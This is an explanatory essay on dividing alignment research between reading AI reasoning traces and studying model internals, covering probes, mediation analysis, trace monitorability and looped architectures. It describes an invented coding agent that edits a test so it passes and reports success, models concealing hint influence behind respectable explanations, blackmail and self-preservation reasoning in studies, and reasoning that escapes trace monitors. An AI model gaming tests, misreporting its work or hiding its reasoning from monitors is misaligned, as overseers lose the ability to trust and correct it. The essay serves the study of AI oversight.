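# Dividing alignment research between reading AI reasoning traces and studying model internals

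## The two kinds of research and why they compete for effort

Alignment research is the technical work of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and of finding out when they do not. Two branches try to find out how a system produces its behaviour. One studies the text that a language model writes while working towards an answer, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought (CoT). The other studies the numbers that the network computes as it runs. Researchers in both hope to catch much the same problems, such as a model cheating on a task or hiding a mistake, and both branches need skilled people, computing time and access to capable models. How much effort each deserves depends partly on how future systems will reason, which nobody yet knows.

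### From tokens to a reasoning trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most current models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how they generate text. The model first turns each input token into a list of numbers encoding the token and its position. Each layer then updates every list twice. An attention step (ATTN) mixes in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step (FF) transforms each list on its own. With h(l) as the lists after layer l, the next layer computes g = h(l) + ATTN(h(l)) and then h(l+1) = g + FF(g). After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the input and repeats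 the procedure to get the next.

The lists h are the activations. They change with every input, but the weights, the numbers learned during training, stay the same while the model is in use.

In this loop, a model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples with intermediate steps before each question. Asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6, a model wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. When the examples gave only the answers, it wrongly replied 27. Including the steps more than doubled the largest models' success rate on the hardest set of word problems, but barely helped or made results worse on one-step problems.

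Those traces came from prompting, whereas a reasoning model learns to produce them in training, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. It rewarded correct answers and a required format and supplied no human-written reasoning to imitate, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the resulting traces were hard to read and mixed languages. To make the next model's reasoning readable, the company added thousands of conversational examples and trained for consistent language.

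The written steps help because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and within one pass information only moves up through them. Layer 5 can use what layer 4 computed at this position and earlier ones, but never what layer 20 computed. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can do in sequence, each using the result of the one before. Writing a token lets the model exceed this limit, because the token carries a result from the top layer back in at the bottom. Li and colleagues tested transformers on serial tasks such as iterated squaring, which means repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. The transformers needed very many layers or failed without a written trace, but succeeded with one as long as they had more than a small minimum number of layers.

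Li and colleagues also prove a general version. A transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers directly can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that a shallow circuit can solve however long the input is. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, provided its lists of numbers lengthen slightly with the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a trace adds little on sequential problems unless its length grows roughly in proportion to the input length, rather than to the logarithm of that length.

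These theorems cover only what some setting of the weights could compute, so a trained model may not use its trace this way, and a person may not be able to follow it. To test how trained models use the trace, Wei and colleagues had them write a row of dots in place of the steps, and accuracy was about the same as with no steps. Dots give the model extra passes but return no intermediate result to the first layer, so in those models the content of the steps seems to explain the gain in accuracy from writing them out.

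### One tampered test, two methods

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs programs, to fix a function that adds up invoices. A test expects 108.00, but the function returns 107.99. The agent changes the expected value in the test to 107.99, reruns the tests and reports that everything passes.

A trace monitor is an automated system, often a second language model, that reads the agent's trace and other relevant information and flags what looks harmful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) define it this way in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and add that the developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. Suppose the invoice agent's trace contains the line "I can't find the rounding bug, but changing the expected value would make the test pass." The monitor flags it and the company's software stops the edit.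 If the trace instead contained "the expected value looks out of date, so I'll correct it", the monitor would have only the edit and a plausible excuse to judge from.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the standard form. To build one, the company collects earlier runs, labels each as honest or tampering, and records the activations while the agent was writing code. In a simplified example, each record holds three numbers (a real one holds thousands). The tampering runs average (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and the honest runs average (0.2, 0.1, 0.5). Subtracting the honest average from the tampering average gives a direction, (0.7, 0, −0.1). To score a new record, the company multiplies each entry by the matching entry in the direction and adds the results. The tampering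 average scores 0.59 and the honest average 0.09, so the company sets its alarm halfway, at 0.34. While the agent edits the invoice test, its activations are (0.8, 0.3, 0.4), which score 0.52 and set off the alarm.

The method is attractive because the alarm could go off even when the trace sounds innocent. But the score comes without reasons, and it depends heavily on the labelled runs. If the company labelled only deleted tests as tampering, the alarm might miss an altered expected value. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about a probe for the concept of cats, because researchers who record a model's activations in some cat-related contexts will have left out others.

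Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a real case close to the invented one. In *HACKTRACE*, they trained classifiers on the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, as it wrote code and sometimes rewrote its own tests. Because the model computes these activations anyway, monitoring took about 8 milliseconds and needed no further run of a language model. A trace monitor that is itself a language model needs more time and compute because it has to process the trace.

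Internals methods read a model's activations or weights. Probes are the simplest of these methods. Mechanistic interpretability is the most ambitious, and aims to explain behaviour by identifying the network's internal representations and computations. For the invoice agent, that would mean finding the parts of the network that, given a failed test, produced a plan to edit the test.

### How trace monitoring became a research programme

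Wei and colleagues were trying to improve accuracy. They noted that a trace offers "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but said that fully describing the computation behind an answer remained an open question. A history from the Stanford AI Lab describes later work on this idea. In 2022 the researcher Tamera Lanham proposed, in a blog post, using automated tools to scan a deployed model's reasoning. In November 2023 Naihin and colleagues built a monitor that read both the "thoughts" and the actions of AutoGPT, an early agent, and found that the thoughts helped it catch unsafe behaviour. Almost nothing more was published on the idea for the next sixteen months. The Stanford researchers suspect that others were waiting for models whose traces mattered more, though they concede that the published record isn't enough to settle this.

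OpenAI announced such a model, o1, on 12 September 2024. It had trained o1's chain of thought with reinforcement learning, and the model became more accurate the longer it reasoned. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described the trace as an opportunity for monitoring if it was faithful and legible, and said that the company therefore could not train user preferences or policy compliance into it. OpenAI also decided to show users a summary instead of the raw trace, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. As a result, researchers outside the company could not read the raw traces of a model well suited to trace monitoring.

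The term "CoT monitoring" first appeared in a March 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues, according to the Stanford account. In July, Korbak, Balesni and 39 co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published the agenda paper, which called monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity". They gave two reasons to expect a monitor to work. A transformer has to use its reasoning trace as working memory on hard enough tasks, and current models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Only the first reason rests on the architecture, and it doesn't guarantee that a monitor would see incriminating reasoning, which could stay in the activations while the model writes out harmless steps.

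They consider the opportunity fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it. More reinforcement learning may pull traces away from readable English. Developers may directly train traces to be shorter or look inoffensive. Training aimed at the final answer may reshape the trace as a side effect. Developers may also adopt architectures that do long reasoning in activations. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) called this last possibility probably the most worrying of the four.

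Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models, and weigh them in decisions about training and deployment. A developer might, for instance, go back to an earlier version of a model if its traces became less readable during training. They thought a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning directly made a model much better aligned. They also listed open problems for other researchers, including how to measure monitorability, which training pressures damage it, and whether models can disguise their reasoning on purpose. They recommended investing in trace monitoring "only as an addition to existing safety research directions and not as a replacement."

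OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) soon introduced evaluations of the kind they had asked for, in December 2025. A month later *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, endorsed most of the recommendations. It went further on architecture, advising developers to prefer, other things being equal, designs that need a written trace for long reasoning until interpretability offers similar insight.

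### The allocation problem

"Only as an addition" is sensible advice about what not to abandon, but it doesn't help a laboratory decide where to assign its next researcher. If a laboratory hires ten people for alignment work, each can have only one main project. The two kinds of research also compete for computing time, since retraining a model to find out what damages its traces uses processors that could be recording and analysing activations. Access divides the field further, because studying internals requires the weights, which outsiders have only for open models such as Qwen3-8B, while studying traces requires a developer willing to show them in full.

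The methods are also at different stages. According to the Stanford AI Lab, trace monitoring went from a new term to industrial use in about a year. Mechanistic interpretability has progressed less steadily. Astral Codex Ten describes excitement in 2023, when researchers found combinations of neurons that seemed to represent single concepts, then gloom in 2024 and 2025, when techniques that had worked on toy networks gave muddled results on real ones. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, explained why his team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for work it could check on today's models. The Frontier Model Forum judged in January 2026 that interpretability could not yet replace trace monitoring. But the two kinds of research overlap. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from Nanda's team, advises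 starting with the simplest methods, and its examples include both probing and reading the chain of thought.

Slow progress in one branch may mean that the problem is too hard or that the easy discoveries are still to come, so it isn't enough reason to reduce effort there. The decision should rest on the marginal return, the extra value that the next unit of research effort produces. For both branches, that depends on what future systems are like. If they keep reasoning in text that people can follow (legible deliberation), work that keeps traces readable will remain useful. If long reasoning moves into activations (opaque deliberation), trace monitors will lose most of the text they rely on. A third possibility is that much of the behavior that matters comes from implicit dispositions, tendencies that training has fixed in the weights and that the model never weighs as considerations. In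 that case, even a complete and accurate trace could omit the cause of an action.

Choosing a monitor for a system already in use is much easier than dividing research effort. The company with the invoice agent can run a trace monitor and a probe side by side, test both on a few hundred known cases and drop the worse one next month. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" and that safety needs "a portfolio of different things". For a system in use, such a portfolio may require only a little more computing. In research, effort given to one approach is taken from another, and the results may arrive only after the systems have changed. The company might be right to buy a trace monitor today while a funder is right to pay for work on probes, if trace monitoring already has plenty of researchers or if the next generation of agents may write less down. Conversely, a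 probe might win every test on the current agent, but research on keeping traces readable could still be more urgent because it has to happen before developers settle on an architecture without readable traces.

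## What it means for behaviour to be governed by deliberation or by disposition

Legible deliberation, opaque deliberation and implicit dispositions call for different research, so a laboratory needs a way to tell which of them produced a given behaviour. It could ask the system for its reasons, but this method often fails with people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by what seems a plausible cause, without being able to observe the actual cause. The researchers could detect the effect of position only by comparing how often shoppers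 chose the pair in each position.

### A test by intervention

The same approach gives a definition for AI systems. If we keep a model's weights fixed and change the content of its reasoning, deliberation governs its behaviour to the extent that the behaviour changes, and disposition governs it to the extent that the behaviour stays the same. Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, a change in behaviour means a change in how often the model does something over many runs.

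When the coding agent altered an invoice test, its reasoning included a line about changing the expected value. A researcher could replace that line with "the rounding error is in the tax step, so I'll fix it there". If the agent then fixes the tax step, its written reasoning was guiding its behaviour. If it still alters the test, something other than the written reasoning was responsible.

If editing an agent's reasoning trace doesn't change its behaviour, the cause may be a disposition or deliberation hidden in the agent's activations. To test for hidden deliberation, a researcher would have to change its content, which requires knowing which activations encode it. Editing the trace can therefore show that the deliberation written in the trace matters, but it can't distinguish hidden deliberation from a disposition.

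### Splitting the effect of a hint

Mediation analysis is a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates it with a drug that gives patients headaches. Some of them take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease, so the drug can affect recovery directly or through the aspirin. For a reasoning model, the input corresponds to the drug, the trace to the aspirin and the answer to recovery. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied mediation analysis to reasoning chains.

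In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher asks a model 100 multiple-choice questions, then asks them again with a hint that a professor favours a particular wrong answer. The researcher also swaps the reasoning traces, so the model must answer a question with the hint using the trace it wrote without it, and a question without the hint using the trace it wrote with it.

| Prompt | Trace | Answers matching the hint |
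|---|---|---|
| No hint (p0) | Written without the hint (t0) | 0 |
| Hint (p1) | Written with the hint (t1) | 60 |
| Hint (p1) | Written without the hint (t0) | 45 |
| No hint (p0) | Written with the hint (t1) | 5 |

Write Y(p, t) for the number of matching answers given prompt p and trace t. Then:

- Total effect = Y(p1, t1) − Y(p0, t0) = 60 − 0 = 60
- Direct effect = Y(p1, t0) − Y(p0, t0) = 45 − 0 = 45
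- Effect through the trace = Y(p1, t1) − Y(p1, t0) = 60 − 45 = 15

Pearl calls this kind of direct effect "natural", because the trace stays as the model would have written it without the hint. A researcher who imposed a chosen trace, such as a row of dots, would instead measure a "controlled" direct effect, which can differ from the natural one. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The drug does nothing if aspirin is held at zero, its natural level without the drug, but works if the patient is given a fixed dose of aspirin.

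The last line of the calculation measures the indirect effect with the treatment present. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that the direct and indirect effects then add up to the total, but notes that the indirect effect can also be defined with the treatment absent. That definition uses the table's bottom row and gives 5 − 0 = 5. The other 10 answers need both the hint and the trace it produced. A researcher could therefore accurately report the trace's contribution as 15 or 5, provided they say which definition they used.

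Attributing the 15 to the trace takes several assumptions. In studies of people, according to *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016), researchers must rule out hidden common causes of any two of the treatment, the mediator and the outcome. They also need an assumption about how outcomes in one hypothetical world relate to the mediator in another, since, as Pearl points out, they can rarely test the same person both with and without treatment. AI researchers, however, can assign both the hint and the trace, and can rerun the same weights on the same question. If they also draw many traces at random for each condition, they don't need the assumption about two worlds.

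A model may not treat a transplanted trace as it would its own. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a scenario in which models can blackmail an employee, and inserted sentences meant to discourage it. Sentences written by hand or taken from another context had almost no effect on average. Sentences the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. If the model in the example disregards an old trace because it fits badly with the hinted prompt, the 45 is too high and the 15 too low.

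The 15 is also a net figure. For example, the trace might have led the model to the professor's answer on 20 questions and away from it on 5. The 15 covers only the effect of the trace's text. As the model processes the old trace with the hint in its prompt, attention brings information about the hint into the activations at every position. Some of the 45 may therefore come from silent reasoning alongside the old text, so the direct effect isn't necessarily all due to disposition.

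### Influence that passes through a trace unmentioned

A trace can have this effect without mentioning the professor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave three small language models hints towards answers they hadn't originally chosen. In at least 80% of the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its trace didn't mention the hint. They then put such traces under the original, unhinted questions, as in the bottom row of the table. When the hint had come from a "Stanford professor", the traces still raised the probability of the hinted answer for every model and every set of questions.

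One weakness is that an automated judge decided which traces mentioned the hint, and it missed about two thirds of those that did, so some of the traces counted as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it. Macar and colleagues avoided this problem by picking their traces by hand. They found 40 exam questions on which a professor's hint made a reasoning model noticeably more likely to give a wrong answer, and for each question they chose one trace that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then cut the trace off after each sentence, added each partial trace to the question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The model gave the professor's answer more often as the partial trace got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. The experiment shows how this can happen, but it doesn't measure how often, because they selected questions where the hint worked.

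Macar and colleagues use the term "nudged reasoning" for reasoning in which a hint affects many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Each resulting sentence may look reasonable. Hinted traces contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, and that word often precedes a change of mind.

Asking the model afterwards doesn't reliably reveal the influence either. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted instructions into the traces of three reasoning models as if the models had written them. The models normally included Einstein over 99% of the time when asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The inserted instructions were to leave him out, either because he was human and the model hated humans or because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Across 50 such questions, the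 expected item then appeared in only 7% to 44% of answers, depending on the model and the reason. When the researchers asked why it was missing, the three models acknowledged the hateful reason in 1%, 5% and 18% of cases, and otherwise mostly gave a more respectable one, such as seeking a diversity of fields.

This resembles the stockings study, but the explanation may be different. The same models acknowledged the milder reason much more often, in 14%, 35% and 71% of cases. A lack of access to the cause would not easily explain why its offensiveness made such a difference. Part of the gap probably reflects training in what is acceptable to say, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had little reason to hide a preference for the right-hand side.

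### Four hard cases

Suppose that the invoice agent always acts on its reasoning, but that training has given it a tendency to think about deadlines and never about auditors. Editing its trace changes what it does, so deliberation governs the choice, but the tendency determines what it deliberates about. Macar and colleagues found a milder version in hiring. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job, keeping each of eight résumés the same while varying the name to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Some remarks, such as that an applicant was overqualified, reliably pushed the model towards rejection, and the name affected how often influential remarks came up. The decision is governed by deliberation because it depends on the considerations raised, but the selection of those considerations depends on the name, and that is disposition if editing earlier sentences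 doesn't alter it. A monitor reading one trace would find only fair comments about an applicant, and would have to compare hundreds of traces to see the pattern.

A model may also settle on an answer before it writes anything, and then write a justification for it. If replacing the justification leaves the answer unchanged, the test correctly shows that the trace didn't determine the answer. But a heavy-handed edit can make the trace seem more influential than it normally is. Hao and colleagues showed that an instruction inserted into the trace can make a model leave Einstein off a list, which doesn't establish that its usual reasoning had put him there. A fairer edit replaces a passage with something the model might well have written instead.

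Macar and colleagues removed ideas from reasoning traces in blackmail scenarios, regenerating the traces until a given idea no longer came back. Removing declarations such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" barely changed what the models did, while removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. They suggest that the declarations are rationalisations. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out a disposition towards self-preservation, which could survive the removal of every sentence that expresses it.

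Training can turn deliberation into a disposition. Suppose a model reasons at length about why it shouldn't alter tests, and its developer trains a successor on the final decisions alone. The successor refuses at once, and editing its trace doesn't change that, so by the causal test its refusal is a disposition. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a training method announced in December 2024, is a mixed case. OpenAI had a model write traces with the relevant safety rules in its prompt, then removed the rules from the prompt and trained on the result. The trained model recalls the rules unprompted, which is a disposition, and then reasons about how they apply. To learn why a model has a disposition formed this way, researchers would do better to look at its training data than at its current trace.

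The last case is an agent that has an explicit goal but acts mostly on learned heuristics. Redwood Research's *How training-gamers might function (and win)* models how higher-level goals, explicit reasoning and learned heuristics relate in capable agents. A training-gamer is a system that tries to score well in training, whatever its other goals. OpenAI uses the related term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. It reports that intermediate versions of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward.

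An invoice agent built like this might open files, read error messages and rerun tests by habit, and consult its goal only when those habits fail. Changing the goal in its reasoning would leave most steps unchanged, but might reverse the one decision that matters, whether to alter the test. So whether deliberation governs the agent depends on whether we count steps or outcomes.

One objection to explaining agents in terms of such goals is that agents may not need them. Reasoning about the grader takes time and tokens, so training could favour heuristics that earn the same score without it. On familiar tasks, an agent using these heuristics would look like one that consults the goal. The two should behave differently when the researcher edits the trace to say that the grader now rewards something else, since only the agent that consults the goal has reason to adapt.

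### Proposals that rely on deliberation

Some alignment proposals rely on deliberation to correct dispositions. In *Deliberative Coherence*, Oblinger (2025) describes systems that can predict their own behaviour accurately, can change their reasoning when it departs from their objectives, and will think through anything within their reach given enough time or high enough stakes. He conjectures that such systems will tend to act on their stated objectives, good or bad, as long as deliberation brings up the relevant objectives and implicit biases are not strong enough to override its conclusions.

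The first condition concerns the problem of the agent that never thinks about auditors. The second requires, in causal terms, that anything conflicting with the objectives have only a small direct effect on behaviour. Much of the conjecture follows from the definition, because a system that can notice and close every gap between its objectives and its behaviour will have few gaps left. Whether real systems will acquire the three capabilities is still an open question. Oblinger argues that competition will force them to, but these arguments are forecasts.

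Oblinger considers the objection that a system might hide bad objectives beneath respectable deliberation, which he calls the poisoned well. He replies that the deception would have to survive constant self-examination, and that a single inconsistency would start an investigation. This assumes that the hidden disposition doesn't affect the self-examination. In Macar and colleagues' experiment, a hint was enough to make the model reconsider less often. A disposition that suppresses the same kind of checking would be protected from the process meant to expose it. Oblinger also notes, in a proposed experiment on blind spots, that a system probably can't know it has one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it will find every knowable gap by deliberating.

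He proposes to test the conjecture in artificially generated biological worlds, so that a model can't rely on remembered examples. Most of the experiments are still outlines. They would measure only behaviour, and he accepts that two systems could behave alike through very different processes. Editing the model's reasoning trace in these worlds would help to distinguish those processes.

A more modest approach, System 2 alignment, takes its name from the psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, stepwise thinking (System 2). It would build on techniques that developers already want for capable agents. In review, a separate check compares an action with written rules before the agent takes it. Developers can also train the agent to deliberate about those rules in its trace. In thought management, the agent or a supervisor asks whether a line of thought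 is worth pursuing and whether a new subgoal conflicts with the original goal. The approach is attractive for its low added cost, since companies already have commercial reasons to stop agents from wasting money or embarrassing the company.

Review can work without an honest trace, because the reviewer can judge the action itself. It therefore depends less on a system's understanding of itself than Oblinger's conjecture does. But if the reviewer is another copy of the same model, it has the same dispositions and may overlook whatever the agent overlooked. Using a different model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models trained on similar data can miss the same things. Reinforcement learning might also move the important reasoning into the activations, so that the trained deliberation no longer controls what the system does. Its behaviour could look good for some time before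 anyone discovered that the written rules weren't producing it.

### Why the distinction is one of degree

On one account, System 2 thinking consists of many System 1 steps, each building on the last. This fits language models well. The weights produce every sentence of a trace, so even the most careful deliberation is a series of trained responses, and the model's tendency to act on the trace's conclusion is also a disposition. Behaviours differ in how much they depend on the content of the trace.

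Zaman and Srivastava found that how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace varies a great deal with the model and the kind of hint. With the professor's hint, more of the effect on Llama-3-8B went through the trace than directly to the answer on two of the three question sets. For gemma-3-4b, the direct effect was significantly larger on two sets. The direct effect generally dominated when they placed the answer in the prompt's metadata, while the effect through the trace generally dominated when they marked the answer with black squares in a series of examples. In Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, traces written under the metadata hint lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

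Deliberation and disposition may rely on some of the same internal mechanisms. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that internal features common to a model's reasoning and its direct predictions had similar causal effects whether the model reasoned first or answered immediately. In such a model, the same stored knowledge can produce either a disposition or a step of deliberation on different occasions.

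How much a model depends on its trace probably also varies with difficulty, since it needs the trace more for long serial calculations than for one-step questions. An estimate such as 15 answers in 60 therefore applies only to one model, one kind of task and one change to the input. The invoice agent might depend completely on its trace when it searches for the rounding error, but hardly at all when it decides whether to report that it hasn't found the error.

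## Arguments about which way AI systems will develop

If models need their traces for long calculations but not for one-step questions, how useful trace reading will be depends on how much of an agent's work requires multi-step reasoning and how much of that reasoning the agent has to write down.

A laboratory couldn't decide which research to fund just by knowing whether future systems will reason explicitly or act on implicit tendencies. In opaque deliberation, a system reasons explicitly, weighing considerations whose content changes what it does, but a monitor reading the trace would see none of this reasoning.

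Suppose a forecaster expects deliberation to govern 80% of an agent's important decisions, with half of that deliberation in readable text. Legible deliberation then governs 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the decisions, opaque deliberation another 40%, and dispositions the remaining 20%. Suppose the next generation of agents deliberates over 90% of its decisions but writes out its deliberation for only a third of those. The legible share falls to 30% and the opaque share rises to 60%. A laboratory that hired trace researchers because it correctly expected more deliberation would still have made a poor choice.

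One agent can combine all three processes. The invoice agent might write out its search for the rounding error, silently work out that changing the expected value would make the test pass, and omit the change from its report out of habit. Predicting which way AI systems will develop therefore means predicting which process will govern most of the decisions that matter.

### Why agents may deliberate more

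One argument that AI systems will deliberate more is that people want agents to do difficult work. A model can answer a familiar problem from a trained tendency, but a hard and novel problem has steps that depend on the results of earlier steps, and a transformer can do only a limited number of these before it has to write something. This is consistent with Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which attributes most gains in capability since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out, rather than to more reasoning in a single pass.

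However, a task that needs written steps today may not need them in the next model. In January 2023, AI researcher Leo Gao guessed that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. One of his test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Redwood Research later found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 128 times out of 128. These models may still look up one fact, then the other, then add them, but if so they do it in their activations. The need for serial steps is therefore a good reason to expect models to deliberate, but a reason to expect legible deliberation only on tasks too long for the network to finish without writing out steps.

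Long tasks also seem to require plans, because an agent that works for days has to track what it has finished, what remains and what would make it change course. Since the trace serves as a transformer's working memory, a plan that guides hundreds of later steps will probably be written as text.

Yet an agent may need less planning than a person would. It could look at the current state of the files and do whatever usually comes next, which turns a long task into a series of short ones. Each short task might need only a habit or some brief reasoning that the agent doesn't write down. The plans that agents do write can also leave out the reasons for a decision, as "Fix the tax step" does. Habits will probably fail most often when something breaks in a way that training didn't cover, so the need for plans depends on how often that happens.

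The most contested premise is that capable agents will reason about their own goals. A future agent might be somewhat better than today's at long tasks and have a memory that lasts from one task to the next. Its developer might train it to clarify what users want, because an agent that misunderstands a task's purpose wastes effort on the wrong subtasks. The invoice agent, for example, chooses better between repairing the function and editing the test if it has worked out that the company needs accurate invoices. The same kind of reasoning can extend to why the agent should serve the company's purposes at all. For that question it has no written goal to consult, only tendencies in its weights that it could interpret in several ways. Because the agent has a memory, a conclusion it reaches once could affect everything it does later.

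Such reasoning could also take an agent far outside its training. People sometimes test a principle by imagining a situation they have never faced. An agent might likewise consider what its values would imply if it ran the company, a situation its developer may never have trained it on. It might decide to keep following instructions, or decide that it had only ever followed them as a means to something else.

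One objection is that thinking about a goal need not change it. People who understand why they get thirsty, and wish they didn't, still get thirsty. Developers have used enormous amounts of computing to train models to follow instructions, and that tendency may be just as hard to reason away. Hunger strikers are a partial counterexample, because they still feel hunger but act on a goal they adopted by reasoning. Developers could also save money by training agents to hand over their results and stop. Few experiments test the premise directly, so it rests mainly on the claim that an agent would find it useful to understand its own goals. Even if that claim is right, the agent wouldn't have to do this reasoning in writing.

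### Why they may write less of it down

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, teaches it to predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that improvements at this stage have made models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all." A model that has learned more facts and shortcuts can recognise answers that a weaker model would have to work out.

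Developers can also move reasoning into the weights deliberately, by training a second model to give immediately the answers that an earlier model reached through long traces. The second model takes less computing time to run because it generates fewer tokens. This kind of distillation can teach it shortcuts and train it to recognize common problems, so its answers may come from a shorter deliberation that isn't written out, or from a disposition. Distillation can't, however, make a network of fixed depth do a calculation that needs more steps than its layers allow.

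A change of architecture could have a larger effect, because it can raise the number of steps that a network does before writing anything. Recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, does this by using the same layers more than once. In a network of 100 layers looped twice, each token goes through five steps:

1. The network converts the latest token into a list of numbers, as any transformer does.
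2. The list passes through layers 1 to 100, and each layer updates it.
3. Instead of choosing the next token, the network sends the updated list back to layer 1.
4. The list passes through the same 100 layers again, with the same weights.
5. The network converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one.

If a network runs all 100 of its layers twice for each token, the token passes through 100 × 2 = 200 layers in series, compared with 100 in a conventional network of 100 layers. Designers can also loop only a middle block. If the first 20 and last 20 layers run once and the 60 between them run twice, the total is 20 + (2 × 60) + 20 = 160.

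According to the newsletter Understanding AI, looped networks are commercially appealing because 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as 200 separate layers, and the network needs less memory because it stores half as many layers. It does as much arithmetic as the 200-layer network, since it still performs 200 layers' worth of operations. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, an article for Fortune, mentions studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Savings like that would have to come from reaching the same performance with a smaller network.

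Two loops replace very little writing in terms of depth alone. A conventional 100-layer network also runs 200 layers in sequence when it writes one token and then processes it, and it runs up to 1,000 by the time it has written ten. But a token carries much less information than a loop. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, and anyone can read it. The looped network sends thousands of numbers back to layer 1, and nobody can read these numbers directly.

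Looping may also help a network use what it has memorised. Suppose a network must work out which airport serves a city and then recall whom the airport is named after. If it identifies the airport at layer 70 but stores the second fact at layer 30, a conventional network has already passed the layer it needs. A looped network reaches layer 30 again. This mechanism is plausible, but researchers have yet to confirm it.

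If a 100-layer network looped through its layers 50 times, it would do 5,000 serial layers of computation per token, as many as a conventional 100-layer network does over 50 written tokens. Redwood Research warns that a large change of this kind could immediately make a model as capable without a reasoning trace as with one.

### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at the time, on 3 September 2026. Earlier that week, the technology publication The Information had reported that Astra used recurrent depth. In Kahn's account, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki and several colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Pachocki also said that the depth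 of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

He presumably meant depth per token, since a long trace multiplies the total depth of any model. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (a round number for illustration), Astra could have up to 200 serial layers per token under his statement, such as 100 layers looped twice or 60 layers looped three times. His statement rules out thousands of layers of unwritten computation between tokens, but we can't tell from it how much of the network OpenAI loops. Astra still has to write a trace on hard problems, according to Understanding AI, though a shorter one than earlier models wrote.

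Several of the experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Lower costs are one reason to do so. Another, Kahn notes, is that hiding part of the reasoning makes a model harder to copy, because competitors can't train their own models on steps it never writes.

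Whether developers hold back may depend on an agreement between them. Korbak, Balesni and a third OpenAI researcher, Jasmine Wang, had pushed inside the company for industry-wide commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. OpenAI dismissed all three around the start of October. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers disputed its account and, according to Understanding AI, believe the dismissals were connected to their work on monitorability.

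### How much a model can do without a trace

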